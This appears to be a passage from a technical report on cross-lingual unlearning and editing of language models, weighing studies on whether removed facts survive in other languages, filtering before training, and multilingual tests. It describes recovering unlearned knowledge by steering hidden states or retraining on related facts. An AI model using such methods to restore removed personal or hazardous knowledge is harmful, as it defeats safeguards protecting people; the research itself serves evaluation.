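| Removal examples in | Asked in English | Asked in the claims' language | Asked in other well-resourced languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller drop, sometimes a rise |
| The claims' language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Half in each | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

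The figures are changes in the number of false answers. Removal in both languages also did less damage. It lowered accuracy on Chinese versions of general mathematics and science questions from 77 to 75 per cent, while removal in the claims' language alone lowered it to 30 per cent.

Lu and Koehn also tried removal in 20 languages, none of them English or any of the other eight. False answers then rose by 30 per cent in English and 117 per cent in low-resource languages. Lu and Koehn suggest that the training pushed the claims out of some languages and into others. The examples may also have been spread too thinly, since there were only twice as many as before and some were in languages that Llama may barely know, such as Kamba and Dyula. The 117 per cent rise may represent few answers, because false answers were less common in low-resource languages to begin with. A larger mixture also worked,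 provided that it included English and the source language, so the risk lies in leaving out those two rather than in using many languages.

If Marsh's details came from Turkish text, the company should therefore use examples in both Turkish and English. The company may not know the source language, but Lu and Koehn found that perplexity can reveal it. A model trained on the false claims in Armenian had a perplexity of 1.09 on the Armenian articles, compared with 3.43 for the original Llama. This signal would be weaker for a fact that appeared only once or twice in the training data.

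These results fit a shared geometry with separate routes better than the other two possibilities. English examples should have been enough if there were one store and no separate routes, and examples in two languages should not have worked in all nine if each language had its own store. But the researchers only counted false answers and did not run a relearning test, so the claims may have been suppressed in every language rather than removed.

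### Removing what the languages share

Instead of adding languages, one could look for the part of the weights that they share. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck used a method called UNLEARN, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train the model on the forget set and record the directions in which its weights change.
2. Compare these with the directions for other tasks, and keep only those specific to the forget set.
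3. Subtract the part of the model's weights that lies along the remaining directions.

The last step is a *projection*. If a model had only two weights, (3, 4), and the forget direction pointed along the second, the projection would change them to (3, 0). Real forget directions usually involve many weights.

Lizzo and Heck's results for removal in English and Hindi came from this method. They also tried removal in every language except one, then tested the one they had left out. The table gives p-values for Llama 4 (above 0.1 is a pass):

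| Tested in | Removed in the best single other language | Removed in all the other languages | Removed in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.254 | 0.310 | 0.369 |
| Spanish | 0.218 | 0.423 | 0.493 |
| Italian | 0.293 | 0.350 | 0.460 |
| Hindi, own script | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.267 |

Using more languages changed a fail into a pass only for Hindi script, where the removal examples included the same Hindi sentences in Latin letters. The other gains are hard to interpret, because a p-value further above 0.1 does not mean the model has forgotten more. Scores also did not always rise. In Aya-23, Spanish scored 0.165 after removal in all the other languages, compared with 0.248 after removal in English alone.

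The damage was also uneven across languages. After removal in English, Llama 3 lost about 3 per cent of its general ability in English, 14 per cent in Spanish and 31 per cent in Hindi script, where the removal did not even pass. Llama 4 lost 21 per cent in Hindi script.

Lizzo and Heck then split the forget directions into those shared by all the languages and those specific to one. Subtracting the shared directions made the model pass in every language while keeping most of its general ability. Subtracting the directions specific to one language made it pass in that language and left the others almost unchanged. They conclude that facts are stored mainly in a shared interlingua, with a smaller part specific to each language.

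The second result complicates that conclusion. Suppose the model names Vienna only if Vienna's score reaches 8, and the shared part contributes 6 while the Turkish and English parts contribute 3 each. Without the shared part, both languages score 3 and fail. Without the Turkish part, Turkish scores 6 and fails, but English still scores 9. The model would then appear to have forgotten the fact when asked in Turkish, even though the shared part is intact. The shared part could also be a route that every language needs, with the fact stored elsewhere. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the languages depend on something in common, but weaker evidence that the fact is stored there.

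Unlearning can also suppress knowledge along a direction that languages share. Xiang and colleagues extracted the direction in which unlearning had moved the hidden states. By steering the states along it, they restored removed knowledge in several languages without retraining. Evidently, part of the suppression was common to these languages, and someone with access to the model could reverse it.

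Researchers who edit models have also looked for parts shared between languages. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, edit through neurons that respond to the same fact in different languages. According to Durrani and colleagues, the method leaves unrelated facts intact but is weaker at carrying edits between languages. It stores its updates outside the model and applies them only when it detects the subject's name in the question, which may explain both results. Verma and colleagues conclude that methods like ROME need either better alignment between languages or information from several languages, so researchers who find a shared part may still have to translate the facts.

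### Acting before the model learns

A developer could instead keep a fact out of the training text. Filtering one language reduces what the model learns, but the fact can still reach the model through another. Some facts reached Persian from English even after Oji and colleagues had removed every Persian mention of the facts' subjects. Lu and Koehn's experiment shows transfer into English. Their English articles about the 100 stories were all accurate, but they report that false claims from each of the other languages appeared in at least 20 of 100 answers to English questions. Elsewhere, however, they give a maximum of 11 for claims in Hausa.

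Filters also make mistakes. One classifier for hazardous biology caught 98 per cent of what it was looking for, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite this example and propose confining unwanted knowledge to weights that the developer can delete later. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, sets aside a small part of the model and treats three kinds of training text differently:

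- Text labeled as unwanted changes only the weights set aside.
- Text labeled as safe passes through the model with those weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabeled text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving some weights for Spanish, and then removed those weights. Even when a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) wasn't labeled as Spanish, the resulting model was about as good at Spanish as if it had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The labeled examples had apparently made the reserved weights specialize in Spanish, so most of what the model learned from unlabeled Spanish was stored in them too.

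This experiment does not test whether a fact can arrive through another language. The Spanish stories were translations of the English ones, which stayed in the training text, and the researchers measured only how well the model predicted Spanish sentences. The model could have retained a character's name or pet from the English versions. To test facts, the researchers would have to label the passages about certain characters in both languages, leave some of the Spanish ones unlabeled, and then ask the model about those characters in both languages. The specialization might be weaker, because Spanish is much easier to tell from English than passages about one character are from passages about another.

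The method seems to remove knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning applied after training. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia. Retraining brought its performance on biology back to normal after 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered text. A model treated with RMU, a post-training unlearning method, needed only 13 million. Shilov and colleagues' method required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation.

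However, a developer has to decide before training what to confine. That is feasible for hazardous biology, but Marsh would probably ask for removal after the model was in use, and reserving weights for every person who might ask is impractical.

### A test in more than one language

Translating the forget set into a few major languages would miss many of these failures. Durrani and colleagues call relatedness between languages the strongest predictor of whether an edit carries over, with script a lesser factor, and *MLaKE* (2025) also found better transfer within language families. But Xiang and colleagues' removals in English affected Turkish more than Russian. Many related languages also share a script, so a test has to separate the two:

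| Pair | Related? | Same script? |
|---|---|---|
| English and German | Yes | Yes |
| English and Turkish | No | Yes |
| Hindi and Urdu | Yes | No |
| Turkish and Chinese | No | No |
| Hindi in its own script and in Latin letters | Same language | No |

Each language pair needs testing in both directions, because removing knowledge in English may also remove it in another language, even if removing it in that language leaves it intact in English. The languages tested should also vary in dominance, including some with little training text, such as Hausa, and some should be left out of the removal examples. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers a benchmark in 174 languages, which could help find gaps that a smaller set misses.

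For every language, the company should record whether the model could state the fact beforehand. Otherwise, a model that could never state Marsh's birthplace in Hausa will appear to have forgotten it. People who know the languages should check the questions, since several editing benchmarks, including the one Lee and colleagues used, rely on unchecked machine translation. The scoring should accept a correct answer in any language, in case the model switches languages as Hwang and colleagues' model did.

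The same questions should cover neighboring facts, such as the birthplaces of other Viennese novelists, in every language. Shao and colleagues found that such facts could survive in the language used for the removal but disappear in others. After an edit, the questions should also cover facts that follow from the new one, such as the country where Marsh was born. After a removal, the company should try to bring the old answer back by steering the model, retraining it on related facts, and asking in the language in which it probably learned the answer.
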